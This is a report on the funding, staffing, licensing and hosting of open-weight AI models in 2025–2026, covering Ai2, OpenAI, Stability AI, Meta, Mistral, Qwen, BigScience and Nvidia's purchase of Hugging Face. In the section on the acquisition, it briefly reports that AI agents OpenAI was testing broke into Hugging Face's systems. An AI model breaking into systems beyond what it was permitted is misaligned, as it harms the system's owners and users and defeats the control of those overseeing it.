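Ai2 announced on 12 March 2026 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf called the cost of open research at that scale "extraordinary" and said the board had to consider whether donations were best spent trying to keep pace.

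How far this exceeds Ai2's means depends on which models it tries to match. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K2, the main training run of a leading open-weight model would cost about $4 million at Ai2's speed and price. Ai2 could probably pay for that, but it would struggle to pay for the experiments, data and staff behind such a model, and to repeat the whole effort several times a year as companies do. Hilf's argument is therefore strong for the very largest models but weaker for models the size of Olmo 3, which Ai2 has shown it can build.

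An immediate lack of money doesn't explain Farhadi's departure, since Hilf said Ai2 had full funding for everything it planned to do in 2026. He and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, so the talks began around September 2025, shortly after Ai2 won a large federal award and before it released Olmo 3. Researchers who wanted to build ever larger models may have left because of what they expected to happen after 2026.

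Later that month, GeekWire reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team, along with three colleagues:

- Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the Olmo project
- Ranjay Krishna, who led the development of Molmo, a family of models that work with images as well as text
- Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer

In May, GeekWire named six more who had gone to Microsoft and put the total at ten or more. The six were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. The group included the core of the Olmo team. By August, Farhadi headed the Superintelligence team, according to GeekWire.

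Ai2's spokesperson described this as "a small number of departures". The ten people who left were about 5% of Ai2's staff of 200, but that figure understates the loss to Olmo. Olmo 3 had only 30 core contributors, and those who left included some of its most experienced researchers. Ai2 can hire replacements, but they will need time to learn how to keep a training run on a thousand chips from failing.

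Lambert left later, and his account suggests that money was only part of why people left. He writes that it was clear after Olmo 3 that changes were coming, and that he never got another big fine-tuning project started. But he also says Ai2 has plenty of resources for research. He had come close to taking an industry job himself and does not blame those who did. He thinks scientists can't easily get support for ambitious work in the public interest.

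Lambert disagrees that Ai2 should leave advanced models to companies. He urged his colleagues to stay as ambitious as possible and to keep trying to influence the most advanced AI research, because AI needs independent voices. He also warns that fully open recipes for fine-tuning are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further behind. He hopes to work on this problem, so he has an interest in drawing attention to it, but he also has more than two years of experience doing this work.

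Lambert and Hilf have different uses of open models in mind. Students can learn how training works from a model that trails the best ones by a year or two, but they can't use it to study methods that companies have invented since. Open researchers may also spend months on questions that closed laboratories have already answered. If Ai2 falls too far behind, its publications will still be useful for teaching but less useful for understanding the AI systems that people use.

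Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive. The board wanted a permanent successor with scientific depth, experience of running a non-profit and a passion for open science, a combination Hilf admitted is rare. In August, Ai2 (2026) still called Clark its interim chief executive, and no headline in its *Newsletter archive* up to November 2026 announces a permanent one.

### The $152 million project

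Ai2's best protection if Allen's fund changes its mind is an award announced in August 2025. Ai2 (2025) reported that the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic science, had committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project to build open AI models for scientific research. The total of $152 million averages about $30 million a year, at least ten times EleutherAI's budget in early 2025.

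Noah Smith, who leads the project, stayed at Ai2, but Hajishirzi, one of his co-principal investigators, left. The award continued after the departures, and in May 2026 Ai2 started using its new computing cluster outside Austin, Texas. GeekWire reported that the cluster runs on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and that Cirrascale manages it. By that month the project had already supported a model that understands video and a more efficient design for Olmo.

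This gives Ai2 a supply of computing that doesn't depend on Allen's fund. But the two funders have their own aims. The NSF wants models that help scientists in fields such as biology, materials and energy. Its award was part of the White House's AI Action Plan, so a future government may have other priorities when the five years end. Nvidia gains from research that makes its chips more useful. AMD, a rival chipmaker, helped Ai2 train its first Olmo, but Ai2 now has less reason to test its methods on AMD's chips.

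The award can't replace Ai2's main donor either. In November 2026, Ai2 was advertising a postdoctoral job, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, at $159,650 a year. If each of its roughly 200 employees cost only that much, the payroll would be about $32 million a year. That is more than the whole award provides in an average year, and the award also has to support computing.

Ai2 has continued to release open models at a fast rate, though many of the new ones are for specific tasks. The newsletter headlines for 2026 include coding agents in February, a new Olmo design in March, a web-browsing agent in April, and models for robots and for predicting how objects move in June and July. On 30 November, Ai2 began a week of four releases, including agents for research and web navigation and a model with new spatial abilities.

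The first release that week was Olmicro, a family of five small language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the family as a successor to EleutherAI's Pythia, which came out in 2023. The largest Pythia model scores about as well as random guessing on a standard multiple-choice exam and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while every Olmicro model can read about 64,000. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints from the Olmicro training runs, along with the data and code. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a skill, or restart training from any of them with a different method.

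Olmicro is cheap to reproduce. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, or roughly 190 chip-hours. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines, or 21,500 chip-hours. At an assumed $6 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $1,200 and $130,000. Pretraining the largest Olmicro took about a thirteenth of the computing in Olmo 3's main run, if both are estimated at six operations per weight per token.

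Models this small can still be useful for testing ideas before an expensive run. The largest Olmicro scored 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, almost the same as the slightly bigger SmolLM3 (56.7), which trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 also predicted the largest model's score from the scores of the four smaller ones, with an error of less than 0.3 points. But the prediction covers only average scores at sizes up to 2.7 billion weights, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a particular behaviour will appear in a model a hundred times larger.

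### Dependence on donors, chips and staff

EleutherAI and Ai2 have relied on outsiders to provide money and computing, and not to hire away their staff. Each dependence needs a different remedy, and the two organisations have had more success with money and computing than with staff.

#### Relying on one donor

A donor who provides most of an institute's money can change its direction without closing it. Ai2 depends on Allen's fund in this way. Ai2 and EleutherAI have both tried to find more donors. Funding from a mix of companies and foundations helped EleutherAI survive as a charity, but it never raised enough to train large models.

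Ai2 has added bigger sponsors, most of which pay for a particular purpose. Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 can't spend that money on the next Olmo. More sponsors make the institute less likely to run out of money, but they do little for its independence if each one chooses what its money pays for. A general endowment would help more, and EleutherAI has never had a large one.

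#### Relying on donated computing

Chips were easier to replace. Donated computing let EleutherAI's volunteers build GPT-NeoX-20B, which they could not have paid for themselves, but a supporter can stop donating once it has paying customers for its chips. Ai2's cluster is a better arrangement because the award covers five years, so researchers can plan several models in advance. The arrangement has also worked so far, since the cluster came online despite the change of leadership.

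Storage is a less visible cost, but a large one for a developer that publishes training data and thousands of checkpoints. In August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled the space it gives Ai2, to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes), and lifted its usual limits on download speed. Ai2 says people have downloaded its models and datasets from the site more than 50 million times since spring 2024. The gift makes Ai2's work easier to obtain, but it also leaves much fully open research dependent on one company's website.

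The other remedy is to train smaller models, as EleutherAI and Ai2 have both done. A non-profit with EleutherAI's budget could afford to train something like Olmicro every year without asking anyone for chips. But it would have to leave research on larger models to others, or wait for someone else to release one.

#### Keeping staff whom companies can outbid

Non-profits have found staff the hardest resource to keep. EleutherAI first relied on volunteers, who drifted away because they had jobs. Paying staff made full-time research possible, but companies still offered several times as much. Ai2 could pay better than EleutherAI and appealed to people's sense of purpose. Schmitt said that this helps with the cost but "only goes so far". The Chronicle reports that top AI researchers can earn more than a million dollars a year.

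The $152 million award did not solve the problem. Hajishirzi, who had a leading role in the project, left within eight months of its announcement. Salary may not have been the main reason, because Microsoft could also offer her group more chips than any non-profit has. An institute could match either the salary or the chips for a few people, but it could hardly match both for a whole team.

Both organisations have done better at making departures less damaging. EleutherAI runs a yearly mentored research programme that introduces new people to its work. Ai2 publishes its data, code and training logs, so whoever takes over can start from the same materials as the people who left. Outsiders can use them too, and Lambert describes visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on Olmo. Some of those students may replace the researchers who went to Microsoft, but companies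 will try to hire them as well.

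## What happens when a company that releases models changes course?

A company can usually pay for the staff and chips that EleutherAI and Ai2 struggle to keep. But it publishes weights because it expects to gain something, and its plans can change. People who have already downloaded a model can keep using it, but they have no right to the next one. OpenAI, Stability AI and Meta have all changed course, for different reasons.

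### OpenAI closes its models, then partly reopens

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk gave roughly a third of the $137 million it raised in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Its mission also attracted staff. Co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

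OpenAI's 2018 charter said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, which could pay investors a limited return and answered to the non-profit's board. Chief executive Sam Altman argued that OpenAI could not raise enough money for advanced research any other way. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and by April 2025 its total investment had passed $13 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.

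In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a paid service and did not release the weights. It said that the revenue would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse of a service more easily than misuse of a published model.

The argument about cost is stronger for later models than for GPT-3. The Chronicle puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million. The $137 million donated over four years would have covered almost thirty such runs if OpenAI had spent it on nothing else. By early 2025, OpenAI was spending more than $100 million to train a single model, which would have used up most of those donations.

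The safety argument has some force because the owner of a service can block an abusive customer, and nobody can do that once the weights are public. But OpenAI was also about to sell access to GPT-3, so keeping the weights private was both safer and more profitable. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision. Biderman objected that a model's developer should not decide who may study it.

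People who had downloaded GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, kept their copies. But GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights, so GPT-2 was soon far behind. EleutherAI's replacements for GPT-3 were all much smaller than it.

OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model for more than five years. In April 2025 it asked developers what they wanted from one. PYMNTS noted that Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral's models were gaining users at the time. In August OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. These give users a free alternative, but OpenAI has kept its most advanced models closed and so has not returned to its 2015 aims.

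### Stability AI runs short of money

Emad Mostaque's London start-up, Stability AI, became famous in August 2022 when it released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. The company hoped to earn money from services and custom models built on its free ones. It also gave computing power and money to outside groups, including EleutherAI and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets of images and captions. These groups produced research and training data that Stability AI could use.

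This plan was expensive because Stability AI paid to train models that other companies could host without paying it, and also supported outside researchers. Mostaque resigned in March 2024. Investors rescued the company with new money a few months later, and it got a new chief executive.

In July 2024 Stability AI introduced a licence that lets researchers, individuals and small businesses use its newer models for free. Companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue have to buy a commercial licence. Stability AI can therefore earn money from models whose weights remain public. People continued to use copies of the earlier Stable Diffusion models under their original terms.

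The groups that Stability AI had supported survived. EleutherAI had other donors by the time Mostaque left, and The Chronicle still listed Stability AI among EleutherAI's funders almost a year later. LAION published a revised version of its largest dataset in August 2024.

Stability AI shows why a company's sincere belief in openness gives users only limited protection. A company that can't pay for its next training run will have no new model to release, even if its managers still believe in open models. OpenAI, by contrast, could have published GPT-3 but decided against it.

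### Meta closes its best model and releases it six months later

Meta published its first Llama model in 2023. In an essay the following year, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta would lose little by giving its models away, because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He also argued that if outside developers adopted and improved Llama, Meta would be less likely to depend on a competitor's platform.

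Zuckerberg said in March 2025 that people had downloaded Llama a billion times, and Meta released two Llama 4 models the next month. But Meta's plans were becoming more commercial. PYMNTS reported that the company intended to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, mainly to strengthen its AI, and was considering paid subscriptions for its assistant. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

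Meta released its next flagship model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. It also began offering developers access to its models through its own service. This weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, because freely released weights would now compete with that service.

Meta began publishing weights again in August with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, and that open weights help safety research across the field. The Indian Express attributes the release to the growing strength of Chinese open-weight models. Both explanations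 may be right, since a company that wants developers to build on its technology has to consider which other models they could use.

According to Meta, the model can run on two top-end Apple desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory. At the usual two bytes per weight, it would need 1.6 terabytes, so it fits only if compressed to little more than one byte per weight. Someone with these computers can keep using the model even if Meta and every hosting company stop offering it.

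Meta released Muse Spark Open, which derives from Muse Spark 1.2, but kept its strongest models, Muse Wonder, available only through its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people would run it outside the company's controls. The model's licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it for free.

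The claim "most capable US open-weight model" excludes the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, though it did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. A chart that Mistral published to promote its own model showed a wider gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming tasks by typing commands. Muse Spark Open scored 6%, Kimi K3 21% and GLM-5.3 40%.

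### Did Mistral publish the weights it promised?

Mistral, a French start-up, did keep a recent promise to release a model's weights. On 6 October 2026 it offered a preview of Large 4, a model with 1 trillion weights, through its own service. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company said it would release the weights by the end of the month, and it did so on 29 October. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* had given the date as 27 October, so the release was at most two days late.

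Users also got a better model than the preview. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral spent the three weeks on further reinforcement learning, guided by customers' comments. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3's.

However, the terms had become stricter. Mistral released the previous model, Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Large 4 has a modified licence that lets users retrain the model and use it commercially, but according to news.at, anyone offering it as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. This protects Mistral from rival hosts but leaves users with less competition on price.

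Mistral had good reasons to keep this promise. It had just raised €3 billion from investors, and it sells itself to European governments and companies as a supplier whose models they can control. It had also already trained the model it was promising, and the deadline was only a few weeks away. A general commitment to openness is harder to rely on because it covers models that don't exist yet and depends on budgets that nobody has approved.

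### What did the Qwen departures change?

Junyang Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026, raising the question of whether the company's open releases depended on a few people. He had shaped its open-source strategy, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. Several senior colleagues also left, including the leads for programming and fine-tuning, and a number of younger researchers reportedly quit the same day. By then, Qwen models had more than 600 million downloads, according to The News International's *Alibaba’s Qwen AI division head resigns shortly after new product launch*.

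Lin did not explain why he was leaving. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set up a task force to direct the work and said the company would invest more in open-source AI. In Business Standard's *Alibaba Group's AI wizard who warned of US-China tech gap steps down*, two Bloomberg analysts predicted that Lin's departure would have little effect on Alibaba's AI development. They thought Alibaba's main problem was making money from AI when so many similar products were free.

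Events in the following months mostly support the analysts. Alibaba was among the largest contributors to Hugging Face in the first half of 2026. In October The Indian Express reported that three Chinese models, including Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8, scored higher than Muse Spark Open on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. The team clearly still trains strong models, but a test score doesn't show whether Alibaba will keep publishing the weights of its best ones.

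Alibaba reorganised the Qwen team's leadership several times before naming Dayiheng Liu head of Qwen's language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. In late November the Qwen team denied that its fine-tuning chief, Zhou Hao, had left, and said it would sue the publisher of the rumour, as TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) reported.

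Alibaba could replace its researchers because it had money and a reason to continue. Wu has pledged more than $53 billion for AI and its infrastructure. The greater risk to Qwen's open releases is probably commercial. Two months before he resigned, Lin said that Chinese companies were "stretched thin" and used most of their computing power to serve customers. A company in that position may reserve its best model for paying customers.

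### Why users end up with an ageing copy

The three companies that changed course left their users in similar positions:

| | OpenAI | Stability AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it opened | A non-profit mission that attracted donors and researchers | To spread its models and sell services around them | To win developers and avoid depending on competitors |
| What changed | It needed investors, and it cited the risk of misuse | It needed a rescue | It began offering access to its own models |
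| What users kept | GPT-2, and later gpt-oss | The Stable Diffusion models already published | The Llama models, and later two Muse models |
| What users lost | The weights of GPT-3 and later flagships | Free use of newer models by larger companies | Muse Spark's weights for six months, and those of Muse Wonder |

A licence such as Apache 2.0 gives users permanent permission to run, change and share a model. The developer can't cancel that permission just because its strategy changes, and it has no practical way to delete copies from other people's computers. But the licence covers only that model and doesn't commit the developer to training a successor, publishing it or using the same terms.

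A downloaded model works as well as it did on the first day, but it has no information about later events unless its users supply it or train the model further. The software around it also changes, so somebody has to keep the model running on new chips and fix any faults. It also falls behind newer models, which can do more.

Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, to estimate how quickly models improve. METR's measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish half the time. By Mozilla's estimate, this length has been doubling every 5.5 months for the best closed models and every 3.9 months for the best open ones. If a model is the best of its kind when its developer stops, the best new model after *t* months can handle tasks longer by a factor of

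R(*t*) = 2^(*t* / *d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. With the closed models' doubling time, the factor is 2.1 after six months and 4.5 after a year. With the open models' doubling time, it reaches 8.4 after a year. Someone who stays with an abandoned open model can therefore fall far behind other open models, as well as behind closed ones.

These figures are rough. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and neither trend has to continue. The loss also depends on what the model is used for. A company that uses a model to sort letters may not need a better one for years, but a company that uses it to find faults in software will soon be at a disadvantage to people with newer tools.

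### Do competitors fill the gap?

Users can switch to another developer's model. In 2026, Muse Spark was closed, but Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek continued to offer open-weight models. The best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones on average, by Epoch AI's main estimate. Cybernews reports that even Mistral, which released no new model between May and October, began offering its customers a competitor's model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in August.

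When a company stops releasing its models, competitors fill the gap only if enough of them can afford to train good models and still have a reason to give them away. When OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, hardly anyone else was publishing large language models.

The current supply also comes mostly from China. According to Mozilla, Chinese developers built seven of the eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August 2026. If one of these developers stopped publishing, users could move to another. But many could stop at about the same time if the Chinese government restricted releases, or if investors began to demand more revenue. Meta, Mistral and OpenAI would still offer alternatives, but the two strongest alternatives have stricter licences than many Chinese models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss dates from 2025.

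The average lag also hides larger gaps in particular skills. Mozilla reports that Anthropic's closed Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional tasks graded by experts. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, in which a difference in points corresponds to a probability of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

By this measure, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In another test, models had to find several pieces of information scattered through a million-token text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 41% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Users who work with very long documents may not find an open model that can replace a closed one.

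People who use a model without modifying it can often switch easily by pointing their software at a different one and checking that the results are still good. Switching is harder for people who have fine-tuned a model, because their changes to its weights don't transfer to another model. Singapore's adaptation of Llama would have cost roughly $152,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A team that had done the same and then moved to Qwen could reuse its training text but would have to pay for the training and testing again.

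Researchers who study how training shapes a model have fewer alternatives than people building products. Kimi K3 can replace Llama in a product, but only a few developers, such as Ai2, publish the data and checkpoints these researchers need.

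## Who controls a released model and the platform it is shared on?

OpenAI and Meta each decided alone whether to publish a model, because each had built its own. When several organisations build a model together, any of them that has a copy of the weights can publish it, even if the others object. Once the model is published, a licence limits what users may lawfully do with it, but developers rarely manage to enforce the licence. Most users rely on Hugging Face to find and download the model, and in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

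### The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5

At least five groups contributed to Stable Diffusion, the image model that made Stability AI famous. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of the video software company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich with leading the work. It also thanks EleutherAI, LAION and Stability AI's own researchers. Stability AI provided the computing power.

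In October 2022, Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove it. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, then opened *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page. He marked the model as disputed but left it online. He wrote that Hugging Face didn't know what the two companies had agreed, and asked both to explain themselves in public.

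Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Esser and Rombach had developed the model. He denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

Valenzuela called the computing a donation, which implied that Stability AI had no claim on the model. Whether it did depends on what the companies had agreed, and neither published a contract. Employers also often own what their staff produce, so Runway, Stability AI and the university might each have had a claim to part of the model.

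One commenter argued that the licence had already settled the question. Version 1.5 was version 1.2 with further training, and the licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to modify and share the model. This is a good argument that Runway could train its own new version and publish it. But the licence didn't settle who owned a version that several groups had made together, and it gave nobody a right to another group's unpublished weights. Stability AI backed down, so no court had to decide.

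Stability AI had a safety reason for waiting. Its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote at the time that the company had held back version 1.5 to do more against illegal uses. Its partners could overrule that decision simply by having a copy. Suppose five groups hold the weights, and each has a 10% chance of deciding independently to publish them. The chance that at least one does so is

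1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Partners can reduce it by agreeing, before training starts, who will hold the weights and who will decide whether to release them.

### How BigScience made decisions

BigScience, a research project with more than a thousand volunteers, agreed on much more in advance. It began with talks between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the French organisations behind Jean Zay, a public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 chips. The organisations granted the project computing time, which it used to train BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion weights. The members intended from the start to give the model to other researchers.

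The BigScience project grew from ten working groups to thirty, covering subjects such as data, model design, testing and law. As Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues explain in *BigScience* (2022), the groups decided by consensus. Before going ahead with a decision, they had to address the concerns of everyone it directly affected and everyone with relevant expertise. They did most of this in writing so that people on different continents could take part, and the group heads held a call every two weeks.

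The members wrote an ethical charter in the same way. Few people contributed until there was a first draft to argue about. The members approved the final version by questionnaire, which reached people with no time for meetings but left little room to debate individual points. The charter's main values, according to *BLOOM* (2022), were inclusivity and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility.

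Legal and ethical specialists in the BigScience project also wrote a licence that prohibits certain uses of its model, BLOOM. *Stronger Together* (2023) explains that the charter sets out the project's values, while the model card, a public description of what a model can and can't do, identifies the risks the licence should cover. BigScience had both the charter and the licence in place when it released BLOOM in July 2022.

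No company owned BigScience, but the project relied heavily on Hugging Face. The project's groups were slow to reach consensus and had the supercomputer only for a fixed period, so they had to do some jobs at the same time that they should have done in order. For example, they should have settled the rules for handling data before choosing the sources. Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to solve problems when a deadline approached, and two of its employees managed the project. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help.

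BigScience never became a legal entity. This made it easier for volunteers to join without their employers' formal approval, but the project could not pay them or cover costs such as data licences. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them.

The organised work ended with BLOOM. Some members moved on to BigCode, which builds models for programming, or BigLAM, which works with libraries, archives and museums. Others joined a European Commission-funded project on speech and text. In a closing survey, almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project, though only 24 people answered. According to CzechCrunch's *Platí méně než konkurence, odmítla 10 miliard od Nvidie*, Hugging Face later stepped back from developing models like BLOOM to control its costs and avoid competing with the developers who use its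 site.

### What licences forbid

Apache 2.0, a long-standing software licence, places no limits on how people use a model. BigScience's licence, a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), allows commercial use but forbids certain purposes. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, and the Llama 4 version also restricts who may use the models.

| | Apache 2.0 | BigScience RAIL | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
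| Forbidden uses | None | Include harming minors, giving medical advice, predicting crimes and publishing text without saying that a machine wrote it | Include military work, weapons development, malware and fraud |
| Who needs special permission | Nobody | Nobody | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, and individuals and companies based in the EU |
| Duties when sharing the model | Include the licence, keep legal notices and mark changed files | The same, and bind new users to the restrictions | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and start a new model's name with "Llama" |
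| Who can enforce it | The copyright owner | The participants in BigScience | Meta |

The RAIL and Llama licences forbid some uses, so neither meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Their restrictions also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model, whereas a developer who fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model can release the result under different terms or keep it private.

Meta's limit of 700 million users affects only a handful of companies, most of which compete with Meta. The limit is based on the number of users a company has when the model is released, so a start-up that grows past it later can keep using that model.

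### Who can enforce them

To enforce a model's licence, the licensor first has to discover that someone has broken it. This is difficult when people run the model on their own machines, because outsiders can't see what they do with it.

The owner must then show that it has rights in the weights. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that a programmer could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. But that case involved code written by people. A training program calculates a model's weights, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects them. If it doesn't, the licence may still be a valid contract, but perhaps only with people who accepted it, not with someone who got a copy from a friend.

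BLOOM's licence is especially hard to enforce. It is an agreement between the user and the participants in BigScience, who have no organisation, staff or budget for legal work, so individual volunteers would have to bring a case themselves. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody has a practical way to do this.

Meta has struggled to control its models despite its large legal staff. When the weights of the first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing copies. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of whom worked for military institutions, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said its terms prohibited this.

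No widely known court ruling has tested the use restrictions in either licence. The restrictions probably affect large companies most, because their lawyers read the terms and their products are easy to inspect. They do little to stop someone who intends to cause harm and works in private.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In late 2025 Nvidia offered to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a valuation of $7 billion, but Hugging Face declined. The Financial Times' *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal* (2026) said the company did not want a dominant investor who could sway its decisions. Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars* suggests a simpler reason, that the company didn't need the money. It had made a profit in 2025, and about half of the $400 million it had raised from investors was still in the bank, as CzechCrunch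 reports.

The investment would have given Nvidia about 7% of Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the whole company for $12,930,300,000, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's shareholders, and employees will get up to $1 billion in shares as an incentive to stay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

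CzechCrunch's *Risk, který se vyplatil* calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million. Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, himself approached Huang during the summer. CzechCrunch reports that one reason was the attack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company wanted more computing power and the backing of a larger organisation to help it grow and improve its security. Hugging Face's earlier concern about a dominant investor applies even more strongly to an owner.

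Besides selling more chips if open models spread, Nvidia would learn early which models and tools developers are starting to use. This would help it decide which models its chips should run well.

#### Promises in a blog post

Huang wrote that Hugging Face would remain open to the entire AI industry and continue to accept open models from every developer. He said developers would be free to choose their models, software, cloud companies and chips, and would not have to use Nvidia's hardware.

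These promises are clear, but the blog post doesn't say how long they will last, who will check that Nvidia keeps them, or what users can do if it doesn't. Nvidia could also keep them all and still favour its own chips. Commenters quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that it could make models on the site run fastest on Nvidia hardware. If Hugging Face's engineers prepared each new model for Nvidia's chips on the day of release and for AMD's a month later, AMD's customers could still use everything on the site, but they would wait a month longer for each new model to be ready for their chips.

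Nvidia has a reason to avoid this, because its purchase would be worth far less if developers stopped trusting the site and put their models elsewhere. But giving its own chips small advantages might help sales without driving many people away.

The promises also depended heavily on Huang. He resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia did not say whether his departure changed its plans for Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026). Lambert, who had left Ai2 earlier in the year, wrote that Huang's departure would be very bad for open models in the United States. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported that Delangue promised to keep working for open-source AI "harder than ever". Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and EconoTimes reports that he resumed the job on 1 December. His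 eventual successor may be less committed to open models.

#### Where the review stands

The US Department of Justice has been asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition, according to two unnamed people cited in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October Reuters report carried by NDTV. Officials asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and how it might use the site to harm rivals. They also asked about Hugging Face's competitors. The department has been investigating Nvidia's wider business conduct for years, and neither inquiry will necessarily lead to a lawsuit.

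On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance and that Nvidia still planned to complete it in the first half of 2027. The Indian Express said the deal might face more difficulty in Europe than in the United States.

Regulators could approve the purchase on the condition that Nvidia keeps Hugging Face neutral. A rival such as AMD could then complain to them if Nvidia broke that condition. If regulators approve the purchase without conditions, users will mostly have to rely on Nvidia's interest in keeping their trust.

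### Why so much software depends on one address

Programmers usually download an open model with a single line of code that gives the owner's account name and the model's name. Hugging Face's software library then fetches the weights and settings from the company's website and keeps a copy on the user's machine for next time.

Anyone can make the library use a different website by changing one setting. But many tutorials, research programs and company systems use the default, and most of their users have never had a reason to change it. The website's owner can remove a model from its usual address, limit how fast people download it or ask them to accept new terms before downloading it.

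IEEE Spectrum criticised Hugging Face for hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5 because people used the model to make images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for the model. Programs that loaded the weights from that page stopped working unless they already had a copy. Other people with copies soon put the model back on Hugging Face under a different account, so users only had to change the name in their code.

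Users can protect themselves by saving their own copies of a model. They can also tell the library to fetch an exact version, so the account's owner can't replace it with a different one without the user noticing.

### What other owners did

#### GitHub under Microsoft

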